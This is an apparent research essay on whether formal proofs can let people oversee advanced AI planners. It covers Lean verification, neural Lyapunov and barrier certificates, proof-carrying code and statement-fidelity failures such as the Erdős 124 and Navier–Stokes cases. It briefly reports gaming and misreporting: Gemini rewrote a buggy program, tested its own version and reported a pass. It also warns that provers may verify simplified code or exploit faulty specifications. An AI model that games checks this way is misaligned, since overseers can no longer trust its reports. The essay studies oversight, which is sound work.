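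Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. Researchers have since turned to larger projects, in which a proof about one function may depend on results already proved about the rest of the code. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses a benchmark in which a model completes or repairs proofs in an existing Lean codebase. *Vero* (2026) examines whether AI agents can build entire verified repositories. Larger projects also need longer specifications, since a sentence or two can't cover everything an operating system should do.

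### The gap between code and its formal model

Kleppmann's argument assumes that the proof is about the code people will run. A common reply is that the proof may be about a simplified model of that code. If a program is in Python or C, somebody usually has to translate it into the proof assistant's language, or describe in that language what each Python or C instruction does. The checker can't verify that the translation or description is accurate.

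A valid proof about a program can fail to describe what the program does if the proof assumes a different kind of number than the machine uses. If whole numbers can be arbitrarily large, it is easy to prove that (a + b)/2 always lies between a and b. But many real programs store whole numbers as signed 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If a and b are both two billion, their sum is too large, and on many machines it wraps around to a negative number. The program then returns an average of about minus 147 million.

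Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, whereas proofs in Verus must account for the limits of Rust's integers. Bursuc and colleagues give this as one probable reason why models did worse in Verus. Part of the gap between 82% in Dafny and 44% in Verus may therefore exist because Verus represents the program's actual arithmetic more faithfully.

An AI system can also verify a simplified version of a program instead of the program itself. The proof engineers who questioned the robustness of proof assistants in January 2026 gave an early version of Google's Gemini a sorting program with a deliberate bug and asked it to write a test. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, ran the test on its own version and reported that the program had passed. The engineers warn that the same can happen with proofs. When the original code is too complicated, a model may verify a simpler version that leaves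 out the complicated parts, where the bugs often are.

Writing the software in the proof assistant's own language removes the translation, and Lean is suitable for ordinary programming. The program still has to be compiled, and the compiler can introduce errors unless somebody has verified it, as with CompCert. Most programmers also use other languages and depend on large libraries written in them. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, makes a similar point about Raft, a formally specified protocol that Verdi and many commercial systems use. It argues that each product is only as reliable as the assumptions of the people or language models that implemented it.

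Developers can also keep the existing code and test whether it matches the model by running both on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. One of the proof engineers has done this with colleagues for GossipSub, a protocol for passing messages across a network. The overseer then has a proof that covers every input to the model, but only test results to connect the model to the real program. If 300 comparisons on random inputs show no difference, she can be 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than about 1% of inputs drawn the same way, and the proof can't make her more certain than that about the code.

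## Certificates from controllers and planners that have no language

Provers and program synthesizers already produce formal output. A controller, the part of a machine that chooses its next move, produces commands such as "push left with a force of 3 newtons". A command is neither true nor false, so premise 2 can't hold until someone connects the command to a claim. Control engineers usually claim either that the machine will settle at a target state or that it will never enter a forbidden one.

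### Proving that a machine settles or stays out of danger

A Lyapunov function supports the first claim. It assigns each state of the machine a number V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the machine moves. The energy of a pendulum slowed by friction behaves roughly like this.

Suppose a controller halves a machine's distance from its target at every step. If x is the machine's position relative to the target and x' is its next position, then x' = 0.5x. Let V(x) = x². The change in V over one step is

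V(x') − V(x) = (0.5x)² − x² = −0.75x²

which is negative for every x other than 0. Each step removes three quarters of V, so the machine approaches the target. A simulation that starts at x = 8 would show V falling from 64 to 16, 4 and 1, but it would cover only that start. The algebra covers all of them. For a machine that moves continuously, V must have a negative rate of change, which engineers calculate from the slope of V and the equations of motion.

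Chang, Roohi and Gao point out in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) that settling doesn't guarantee safety, because a machine can stray very far before it returns. A barrier function addresses this by defining a boundary that the machine never crosses. Suppose the same machine always starts within 1 meter of its target, and there is a wall 2 meters from the target on either side. Let B(x) = x² − 2. B is at most −1 at every starting point and at least 2 at the walls and beyond. If B(x) is zero or less, then x² is at most 2, so the next x² is at most 0.5 and B is still negative. The machine therefore never reaches a wall.

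*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions that a barrier certificate B must meet for continuous motion. B must be positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every initial state, and falling wherever it equals zero. Someone has to define the unsafe and initial states before these conditions can be checked.

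### Learning a certificate from counterexamples

A suitable V for x' = 0.5x is easy to guess, but no general method finds one for complicated machines. Chang and colleagues used gradient descent to train a neural network to represent V and to adjust the controller at the same time. The training procedure penalized the network if V was not positive or not falling at sampled states, or not zero at the target.

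The conditions could hold at the sampled points but fail between them, so a solver called dReal searched the whole region for a state that violated them. Any state it found went into the training data, and learning resumed. The process ended when the solver established that no violation remained.

dReal allows for a small numerical error, but only in one direction. It may report a state that comes close to violating the conditions without doing so, which merely adds an unnecessary training example. If it reports that there are no violations, there are none. An overseer can therefore ignore how the network arrived at V, much as a proof assistant's user can ignore how a prover found its proof. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls this combination of an imprecise learner and a formal verifier unintuitive, but reports that it works on many different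 problems.

The largest system Chang and colleagues tested was a model of a hovering aircraft with six state variables: two for position, one for orientation and three for the corresponding speeds. They had to relax the conditions slightly for this system to avoid numerical problems in the solver. The solver accounted for only about 3% of the running time.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) identifies a more serious flaw in the method of Chang and colleagues. A Lyapunov function proves that a machine settles only if the controller holds the machine still once it reaches the target. According to the paper, the method did not handle this requirement correctly, so its guarantee of convergence is unsound. The formula given to the solver omitted the requirement, and the search excluded a small ball around the target. The solver could therefore be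 right that the formula had no solution even though the theorem did not apply.

Other researchers extended the idea to systems affected by chance, such as a pendulum in gusting wind. For these systems, V only has to fall on average, and the certificate can prove an upper limit on the probability of an accident. If V is never negative, never rises on average, and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, then a system that starts where V is 0.02 has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state.

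*Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) tried to learn a controller and such a certificate together. Training easily got stuck when the controller started with random settings, and the results suggest that the controller needs some training beforehand. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) instead takes a finished neural controller and bounds the probability that it reaches a goal, stays there and avoids unsafe states on the way. By February 2026, *Training with Hard Constraints* had found certificates for random systems with three to five variables, on which an earlier method had failed.

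In the work on finished controllers, a separate network learns the certificate from the controller's behavior and a model of the machine. This is useful for oversight because it doesn't require the controller to cooperate. It also means that premise 2 holds for the controller only with outside help.

### The largest systems certified so far

*Two-Stage Learning* shows how quickly proof becomes difficult as the number of state variables grows. It trained neural controllers for several standard machines and then applied the strongest check it could complete.

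| Machine | State variables | Strongest check completed | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Proof that it converges to a small region around the target | About 4 seconds |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | The same | About 21 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | Proof that it never leaves one region | About 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | More than a million simulated flights | No proof |

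In simulation, the controller brought the 12-variable quadrotor to the target on every flight. However, longer searches often still found states that violated the Lyapunov conditions, so the learned function V was not a valid certificate.

A newer tool, described in *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), is much faster. It uses a network for V made up of flat pieces, like the faces of a cut gem, and checks each piece separately. The lowest value of V on a flat piece is always at a corner, so checking the corners establishes that V is positive. The slope of V is constant on each piece, which makes it easier to check that V is falling.

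In November 2026, Yarbrough and colleagues reported a proof for a two-jointed robot arm with four state variables and a neural controller. Finding and proving V took 3,194 seconds on average, and V had 3,010 pieces. Checking a finished V took 143 seconds, while two leading general-purpose verifiers failed to finish within an hour. The tool also certified a 10-variable epidemic model in 77 seconds, but that model has no controller.

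Barrier functions have been proved valid for systems of similar size. Kranzlmüller and colleagues deliberately overestimate the range of values that B could take over whole sets of states. If this wider range satisfies the conditions, the barrier is valid, so training and proof finish together. Their method took an average of 1.0 seconds for a linear system with eight variables and 1.1 seconds for a more complicated one with nine. These benchmark systems have no learned controller, so the times are weak evidence of how long the method would take with a neural controller.

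Researchers have certified larger systems by exploiting a system's special structure or by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) reports verifying a line of 50 vehicles in 1,108 seconds by using the fact that many of them play equivalent roles. Training and verifying everything from scratch did not finish in four hours. *SCORE* (2026) handles a linear system with 500 variables, but its certificate is statistical, because the method searches for violations by sampling and estimates how bad the worst one could be. In the same test, methods that combined a neural network with a solver could not get beyond two variables within ten minutes.

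Faster tools are unlikely to remove this difficulty. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a V of their kind is co-NP-complete, which puts it in the same class as showing that a logical formula has no solution, so there may be no short way to confirm that a V is valid. A Lyapunov function reduces a claim about the machine's whole future to a claim about its next movement from each state, but the checker still has to cover every state. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also states that the computation its verifier needs grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can eventually make a proof impractical.

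### Extracting a program that is easier to verify

If a neural controller is too complicated to verify, developers can try to replace it with a simpler controller. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method that turns a trained network into a decision tree. Each branching point in the tree tests a condition, such as whether the ball is to the left of position 12, and each path ends in an action.

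VIPER runs the current tree, records the states it reaches, and looks up what the network would do in each of them. It then trains a new tree on all the examples collected so far. States where a wrong action would do more harm count for more, which lets the tree stay small without making serious mistakes. A tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score on the video game Pong.

Bastani and colleagues could not prove that this tree always wins, because they had no equations for how the game works. They wrote a simpler version in which the player faces a wall, and extracted a 31-node tree that matched its network's perfect score in 50 trial games. They then used a solver to check whether the ball, starting in the top half of the screen, could ever get past the paddle.

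The solver found that the tree could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and might miss. The original network did not make this mistake, although Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it made others. They fixed the problem by adding a node to the tree, and found that a slightly longer paddle would also have worked. With either change, the solver proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than about five seconds.

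The extracted tree is therefore a different controller from the network, so a proof about the tree doesn't cover the network. Developers have to run the tree itself for the proof to apply, and it may perform worse. In a simulated running task, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored about 4% lower than its network.

A large tree can also be hard for people to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person can always look up the rules behind one action of a VIPER tree, but can't work through a deep tree without help. A solver can still check a deep tree against a stated requirement, but the tree is much less useful to an overseer looking for problems that nobody specified.

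The same approach might work for a planner if a small program could do its job. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to deploy ordinary code instead of neural networks depends on small programs being able to do the job of much more capable systems. Results on Pong and pole-balancing give little reason to expect that a general planner would fit into a program small enough to verify.

### Code that comes with its own proof

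Proof-carrying code makes the supplier of a program responsible for proving it safe. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) described how a computer could accept a program from an untrusted source without examining who wrote it or how. The recipient, called the code consumer, publishes a safety policy specifying which operations are allowed and under what conditions. A fixed procedure uses the program and the policy to calculate a logical formula that is true only if the program complies. The supplier, called the code producer, finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the program.

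The consumer recalculates the formula and checks the proof. If somebody changed the program along the way, the proof will normally fail. If it still passes, the changed program also complies with the policy. Once the proof has passed, the consumer can run the program any number of times without checking again. The proof is about the machine code itself, so the consumer doesn't have to trust a compiler.

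This division of work suits a successor system well. The system could be arbitrarily complicated, as long as it or an attached prover supplied a valid proof with each program or plan. The overseer would have to trust only the proof checker, the procedure that calculates the formula, and the policy.

However, the proof shows only that the code complies with the policy. Necula's main example is a function that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires it to read only permitted parts of memory and to return a whole number, so a function that always returned zero would also comply. Such a policy is reasonable for a computer that only needs to protect its memory from someone else's code. An overseer who wanted to know whether a plan was any good would have to add criteria for that to the policy.

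### From named variables to learned representations

An overseer can use a barrier function without certifying the planner. Kranzlmüller and colleagues mention a related tool, the control barrier function, which helps choose safe actions while a machine is running. Suppose a planner can move the earlier machine by any distance, and the machine is 1 meter from its target. If the planner proposes moving it 0.3 meters farther away, B becomes 1.3² − 2 = −0.31, and a checker can allow the move. If it proposes 0.8 meters, B becomes 1.24 and the checker blocks the move. The planner could be a network of any size, because the checker needs only the proposed move and the resulting position. This works as long as a safe move is always available, and here the machine can stay where it is.

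This is the most promising route to overseeing a general planner, but it depends on people naming the right variables. In the example, they knew that x was a distance in meters and that the wall was 2 meters from the target. Every proof above that a machine settles or stays safe also assumes that the real machine follows the equations of motion that people supplied. A planner that took on a new task every hour would need new variables, equations and unsafe states each time, as well as a new certificate.

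Even in the Pong experiment, people had to supply the variables. The original network played from images, but the tree received the ball's position and velocity, along with measurements of the paddle's movement. Bastani and colleagues consider this acceptable for safety-critical systems, since most verification needs a model expressed in such variables. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* notes that more recent methods assume a separate neural network that finds the objects in an image. If that network misses an object, the machine can hit it even when a proof about the tree is valid.

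A JEPA planner like those LeCun is developing widens the gap, because it plans with lists of numbers that its encoder, the network that processes observations, has learned to produce. In principle, someone could learn a Lyapunov function for these numbers and prove that the predicted list always moves toward the list for the goal. The proof would be about the planner's predictions and would not show whether a person was standing in the robot's way. These lists are also typically far longer than the ten or so variables that current tools can handle when the problem has no special structure.

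To prove that the robot avoids people, someone would have to specify which lists of numbers represent a collision. Suppose an arm is at position p, a person's hand is at position q, and the encoder outputs p + q and p − q. They collide when p equals q, which makes the second number zero. An engineer who knew how the encoder worked could therefore define the unsafe set as every output whose second number is zero. A trained encoder comes with no such formula, and information about the hand may be spread across hundreds of numbers.

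The encoder may also have discarded the information. If it kept only p + q, an arm and a hand both at 3 would produce 6, and so would an arm at 1 and a hand at 5. Only the first is a collision, but no unsafe set defined on the encoder's output could include one without the other. JEPA doesn't have to reconstruct the image, so it may discard details that matter for safety but don't help with prediction.

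Developers could train another network on human-labeled examples to recognize danger from the planner's internal numbers. They could then define the unsafe set as everything this network flags and try to prove that the planner avoids it. If the training examples included no child crouching behind a box, the network might not flag that situation, and the proof would still pass.

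## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A proof can miss what people care about even when no robot or learned network is involved, because somebody still has to express the question in a formal language. Statement fidelity is the degree to which a formal statement matches what the people relying on it meant. Premise 3 assumes that it is high but, as in the Riemann case, a checker can't test this. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out that a formal statement can be well-formed, provable and still wrong. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Lean determines exactly whether a statement compiles, but human or AI judges have to assess its meaning.

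A mismatch can be very small. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports an audit of five sets of Lean problems used to test provers. In two of them, the auditors found problems whose meaning had changed because Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero. There, 3 − 5 is 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 is 5, and the rule a − b + b = a does not always hold.

### Theorems with impossible conditions

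Suppose a traveler's passport will arrive in p days and her flight leaves in f days. A formal statement about her trip has three conditions:

1. p is at least 14.
2. f is at most 10.
3. p is at most f.

Each condition looks reasonable. The passport office needs two weeks, the flight leaves within ten days, and the traveler needs her passport before she flies. But conditions 1 and 3 imply that f is at least 14, which contradicts condition 2. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean will accept a proof that every trip meeting these conditions costs less than $500, and also a proof that every such trip costs more than $500. Logicians call such theorems vacuous. They are valid, but useless because no trip meets the conditions.

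*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a case from a project to formalize a reference work on mathematical functions. The formal version of an entry on the zeros of the Fresnel integrals included two contradictory conditions, one that a list of zeros was complete and another about their order. A translation of the statement back into prose had passed as faithful, and reviewers found the contradiction only when they examined the proof.

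The project now replaces each theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, most likely because the conditions contradict each other. The test would catch a straightforward proof about the passport. But a prover could evade it by adding a step that uses the conclusion, so passing the test doesn't show that the conditions are consistent. An overseer can get stronger evidence by asking for an example that meets all the conditions, such as one possible trip.

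*Vero*, the benchmark of verified software projects, lets an AI agent report a faulty specification with a machine-checked proof. The agent can prove that no program meets a specification, or that no single program meets several specifications together, even though each can be met separately. The benchmark's developers used such reports to correct it. This method relies on the agent reporting faults, but a prover rewarded only for accepted proofs would do better to exploit them.

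### A definition that every motion satisfied

A faulty definition can make a theorem trivial even if its conditions are consistent. In *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, Miller (2026) describes directing an AI system to write Lean proofs about an equation for the average behavior of many interacting particles. A moving distribution of particles counts as a solution if a certain identity holds for every function in a "test class", which should contain every smooth function that is zero outside some bounded region.

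The first version of the definition used a symbol whose meaning had changed in Mathlib. The symbol now required the functions to be analytic, which is stricter than smooth. An analytic function that is zero throughout some region, however small, is zero everywhere, so the test class contained only the zero function. For that function, the identity reduces to 0 = 0. Every motion therefore counted as a solution, including one in which the forces acting on the particles had no effect on them.

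The code compiled, and the list of axioms could not reveal the problem. Miller found it by reading the definition, confirmed it with a thirty-second query, and corrected it in twelve places. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites this case as a reason a person or an agent must compare each formal statement with the intended claim.

### Erdős problem 124

In Miller's case, the formal definition differed from the mathematics on paper. A formal statement can also match a written problem that isn't the intended one.

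Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved its answer in Lean. In November 2025, Nguyễn asked the Lean community how important the new result was (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025). Kevin Buzzard replied that someone familiar with Erdős's problems should first confirm that the formal statement was right.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects these problems, confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question. But Erdős had published two versions of it. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with three coauthors, and Aristotle's proof apparently didn't address it. The easier one appeared in two collections of problems that Erdős published by himself in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version there and miswritten it.

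Harmonic's Boris Alexeev believed the formal statement matched the problem on the website, according to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. Terence Tao explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Nobody noticed this until Aristotle found a proof within hours.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao et al., 2026) defines faithfulness as preserving the meaning of the informal source. The formalization apparently met that standard, but an overseer needs more, because the source may not express what its author wanted. Comparing the two texts would not have revealed the missing hypothesis, since it was missing from both. Such errors may also be more common among the problems a prover solves than among those it attempts. If a prover attempts hundreds of open problems,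 the ones it solves first will tend to include those that a mistake in the wording made easy.

### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

OpenAI published its September 2026 proof about the equations of fluid flow as a paper, with Lean code that it said formalized the paper's results. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of the paper with parts of the code and found that they did not match.

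People use the word "autoformalization" for two different tasks. In the first, somebody has already stated a theorem correctly in Lean, and an AI system receives a prose proof of it. The system succeeds if it produces any proof of the theorem that Lean accepts, so its success doesn't show that the prose proof is correct. In the second, the system has to translate a whole text, including its definitions, intermediate results and arguments, without changing what they mean.

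For example, let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. Bastounis and colleagues wrote an incorrect proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate this argument into Lean, and it returned a proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, although the original argument was wrong.

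The system had to depart from the text here because Lean would have rejected a faithful translation. Even when the prose is correct, revising code until Lean accepts it does not ensure that the code keeps the original argument.

Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper shows a similar change in research mathematics. The lemma concerns an operation, written N⁻¹, that reverses a derivative taken in one fixed direction. It limits the size of the result and its first m derivatives in terms of the original function F. If ‖F‖ᵣ is the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order r, the two versions are:

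- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that may depend on m. The paper uses four extra derivatives of F, and the closest Lean result uses five. The Lean result is weaker because ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ can be much larger than ‖F‖ₘ₊₄.

The difference comes from the proofs. Both treat F as a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. Reversing the derivative can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, where |k| is the size of the pair, and each extra derivative compensates for one such factor. Four extra derivatives leave terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, fast enough for their sum to be finite. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, so it needs one more derivative.

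Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version contains a quantity that the paper's version lacks, and its proof uses a different argument. They asked GPT-6 Astra about both passages, and it agreed that they did not match. Its agreement is weak evidence because the prompts had already expressed the concern, but readers can compare the formulas themselves.

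The study doesn't claim that OpenAI's prose proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of its authors, thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked only one, and mathematicians still have to review the other. Buzzard said in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

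### What has to be faithful when there is no prose proof

The Navier–Stokes study is a strong argument against using Lean to check a prose proof, but a much weaker one against using it to oversee a successor system, which would offer no prose proof to check. An overseer who asks whether p(x) can be negative needs a correct statement and a valid proof, and in the polynomial example GPT-6 Astra supplied a valid proof. It doesn't matter to her that someone else had a bad argument for the same conclusion.

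The intermediate results matter less for the same reason. Lemma 8.6 can require five extra derivatives as long as the rest of the Lean proof works with that requirement. If she wanted to use the lemma for something else, she would have to rely on the Lean version rather than the paper's.

This leaves the overseer to check the main statement and every definition it depends on. Miller's faulty test class and the two versions of Erdős's problem would therefore be just as misleading if a system without language had produced the proofs. The overseer would also have one fewer chance to notice the mistake, since a prose argument that never mentioned the forces between particles might have seemed suspicious.

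### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. No algorithm can do this for every program.

Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook that chooses a polynomial p from a long list and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then defines r as 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is elementary algebra if r exists. But if the equation has a solution for every natural number n, no such smallest n exists and r is undefined. They argue that in that case a faithful translator must refuse to translate the remark.

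For example, if the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so r doesn't exist. Lean can still accept a translation, because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. Then n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the remark becomes 4 = 4.

Someone who could solve the halting problem could test any single n by asking whether a program that searches for a solution would ever stop, but they would still have infinitely many values of n to test. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always tell whether r exists when the polynomials have at least nine unknowns besides n, even if it has access to a solution to the halting problem. The question gets harder without limit as the definitions get more complicated.

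This rules out a translator that handles every possible text and always gives either a faithful translation or a correct refusal. It doesn't show that ordinary texts are hard to translate, or that any particular formal statement is wrong. It allows for a translator that reports when it can't decide, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that translators will often have to do this. A similar limit applies to provers, which still prove many useful theorems.

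A translator could also state the assumption explicitly, as in "if n is the smallest such number, then …". If no such number exists, this theorem is vacuous. The result therefore implies that no tool can detect every vacuous theorem. But this limit doesn't explain the failures described above, because people recognized those once they examined the statements.

### Ways to check a statement

One remedy is for people to write the formal statement before the prover starts work, so that it cannot choose an easier one. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) proposes a collection of "challenge files" that state open problems in Lean and leave the proof blank, for use with tools such as Comparator. It warns that a challenge file could itself be wrong.

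In the same discussion, Timothy Chow considers it much harder to confirm that a Lean statement matches an arbitrary lemma from a new paper than a well-known conjecture, even if the lemma's author cooperates. Many people have inspected the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved. An overseer's question about a new plan would usually be more like the lemma, because somebody would write it for a single purpose and few people would read it.

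Comparison tools can help if a trusted formal statement already exists. *Beyond Compilation* mentions a method that searches for a proof that two formal statements are equivalent, and Lean can check any proof it finds. The overseer still has to know that the trusted statement means what she wants. Without a trusted statement, a person or an AI judge has to compare the Lean code with prose.

AI judges have sometimes done a bad job of checking whether formal statements match their intended meaning. In 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and it had relied mainly on other AI systems for this check. Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined that book and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error.

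Researchers are trying to make automatic comparison more precise. Feng and colleagues' benchmark tests judgments about individual phrases instead of whole statements, and contains 4,982 links between phrases and the corresponding Lean code. Such judgments could at least show a reviewer where to look. *MathAtlas* (2026) adds tests of whether definitions match, which it says earlier work on measuring faithfulness had left out. *The Faithfulness Gap* reports that automatic scores led to a 47% reduction in the share of translations that drifted from the source, so the rate was still more than half of what it had been.

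A third approach is to prove things about the statement. In the Riemann case, volunteers derived an equivalent inequality that was easier to read. Another useful test is whether a definition excludes what it should. Miller could have asked for a proof that particles ignoring the forces on them are not a solution. Under the faulty definition, this would have been impossible to prove and easy to disprove. A sorting specification that accepts a program returning only empty lists fails the same kind of test. These tests are particularly useful for a successor system because they require no prose, but somebody has to think of them.

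Translating the formal statement back into prose is easier for the reader, but the Fresnel case shows that a translation can look right even when the statement's conditions contradict each other. Bastounis and colleagues add that someone must then establish that the translation is faithful, which is the original problem in the opposite direction. A successor system would also need a separate language model to produce the translation.

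### Checking the question instead of the answer

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that a machine check the proof and a person check the statement being proved. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A person can check the Lean version of that sentence fairly quickly, but Bastounis and colleagues report that Anthropic's formal proof runs to 13 million lines. Miranda acknowledges that formalizing a statement is difficult and considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

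Fermat's theorem is unusually easy to check in this respect because its statement uses only arithmetic. Miranda says that a person has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and the definitions can be long. Buzzard's example is the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which states that two quantities associated with a curve are equal. Mathlib defined neither quantity when he wrote in November 2025. Someone would have had to write and check both definitions before anyone could check the one-line statement of the conjecture.

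Nobody has established how long a statement can become before people can no longer check it reliably. Length isn't the only difficulty, since Miller's error was one symbol in a definition of a few lines. If each new definition independently has a 1% chance of containing an error that reviewers miss, a statement that depends on 10 new definitions has about a 90% chance of being free of such errors, however long its proof is. With 100 definitions the chance is 37%, and with 500 it is less than 1%.

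Shared libraries make a formal statement more likely to match what was meant, because many people read and use the same definitions. Overseers can also measure how often their reviewers make mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* suggests rechecking a random sample of comparisons, which would also show whether agents are already better at the task than people. But even this much smaller task takes time, and the paper released its swarm's work before checking that the Lean statements matched the claims in the swarm's draft papers.

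An overseer could divide a long specification into parts, or prove short consequences of it and read those instead. For a travel plan, she might ask for a proof that every trip the specification allows starts after the passport arrives. She could then check this requirement without reading the rest of the specification, but she would have another statement to check for each further concern.

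## What a proof can say about the physical and social world

A proof about the world starts from a model of the world and shows that a property holds if the model does. If the model is wrong, a formal statement can match what an overseer meant and still mislead her about what will happen. A checker can confirm that the property follows from the model but not that the model is accurate, because it works only with symbols. Premise 4 is that the model's assumptions hold, and an overseer needs measurements, experiments or long experience to support it.

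The controller that halves a machine's distance from its target at every step has a valid certificate, V(x) = x². Suppose that the target is at the top of a low hill, which the engineers left out of their equations. The controller still removes half the distance at each step, but the machine also slides downhill, which adds 60% of the distance it had at the start of the step. The distance is therefore multiplied by 1.1 at each step instead of 0.5, and V rises by 0.21x² instead of falling. A machine that starts 1 meter from the target hits the wall 2 meters from the target on the eighth step. The certificate is still valid for the engineers' equations, so any checker would accept it again.

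Wi-Fi security failed in a similar way in 2017. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a secret key, and researchers had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret. Other researchers then found that an attacker could replay one of the messages and make the device install the same key twice. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat, which let the attacker decrypt some of the traffic without learning the key. The proof was correct, but its model did not include when a device installs the key.

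### Smith and Fetzer on program verification

Smith (1985) made the general argument in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles. Its radar had picked up the rising moon, and the system's designers hadn't anticipated that it would. Officials judged an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. Smith argues that a proof that the system's program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

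Smith argues that every model has to leave things out, because nobody could think or calculate with all the detail of the world. A model for setting drug doses includes a patient's weight and ignores her taste in music. Traffic lights that detect cars by their metal often miss bicycles. But a computer that injects a drug or changes a light acts in the real world, including the parts its designers left out of the model. Logicians have a precise theory of how a description relates to a model, but according to Smith, nobody has a theory of how the model relates to the world, and proofs of correctness don't address that relationship.

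Smith also warns that people looking for provable claims tend to shift their attention from results to internal signals. Engineers can prove that a system will raise the voltage on a wire by 3 volts, but people want to know whether it will launch a missile only if an attack is real. The overseer of a planner without language could easily make the same shift, since claims about the planner's commands are much easier to prove than claims about their effects.

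In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that deduction doesn't apply to a program running on a machine, whose behavior depends on physical causes. He concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform. In the angry letter *Editorial Process Verification*, researchers replied that he had misrepresented their goal, which was never an absolute guarantee. Fetzer had some grounds for thinking it was, because Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had written that people could in principle deduce every consequence of running a program from its text.

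If verification doesn't promise complete reliability, Fetzer's argument shows only that it has the same limits as any engineering calculation. A calculation of the load on a bridge also describes idealized steel. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Imperfect models can therefore be very useful, depending on how often the world differs from them and what happens when it does.

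The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson has restated Smith's point more recently. In a passage that egdaylight quotes, she writes that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other, and that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro recommend Leveson's textbook on safety engineering but are much more optimistic about proofs. They propose "provable contracts", secure hardware that controls a machine and lets it act only after checking that the action complies with a formal specification. Suppose terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. With provable contracts, the design software would reject dangerous designs, data centers would not run uncertified programs, the DNA synthesizer would not operate without a proof of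 safety, and the drones would stay on the ground. Any one of these barriers, if it worked, would stop the attack. Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

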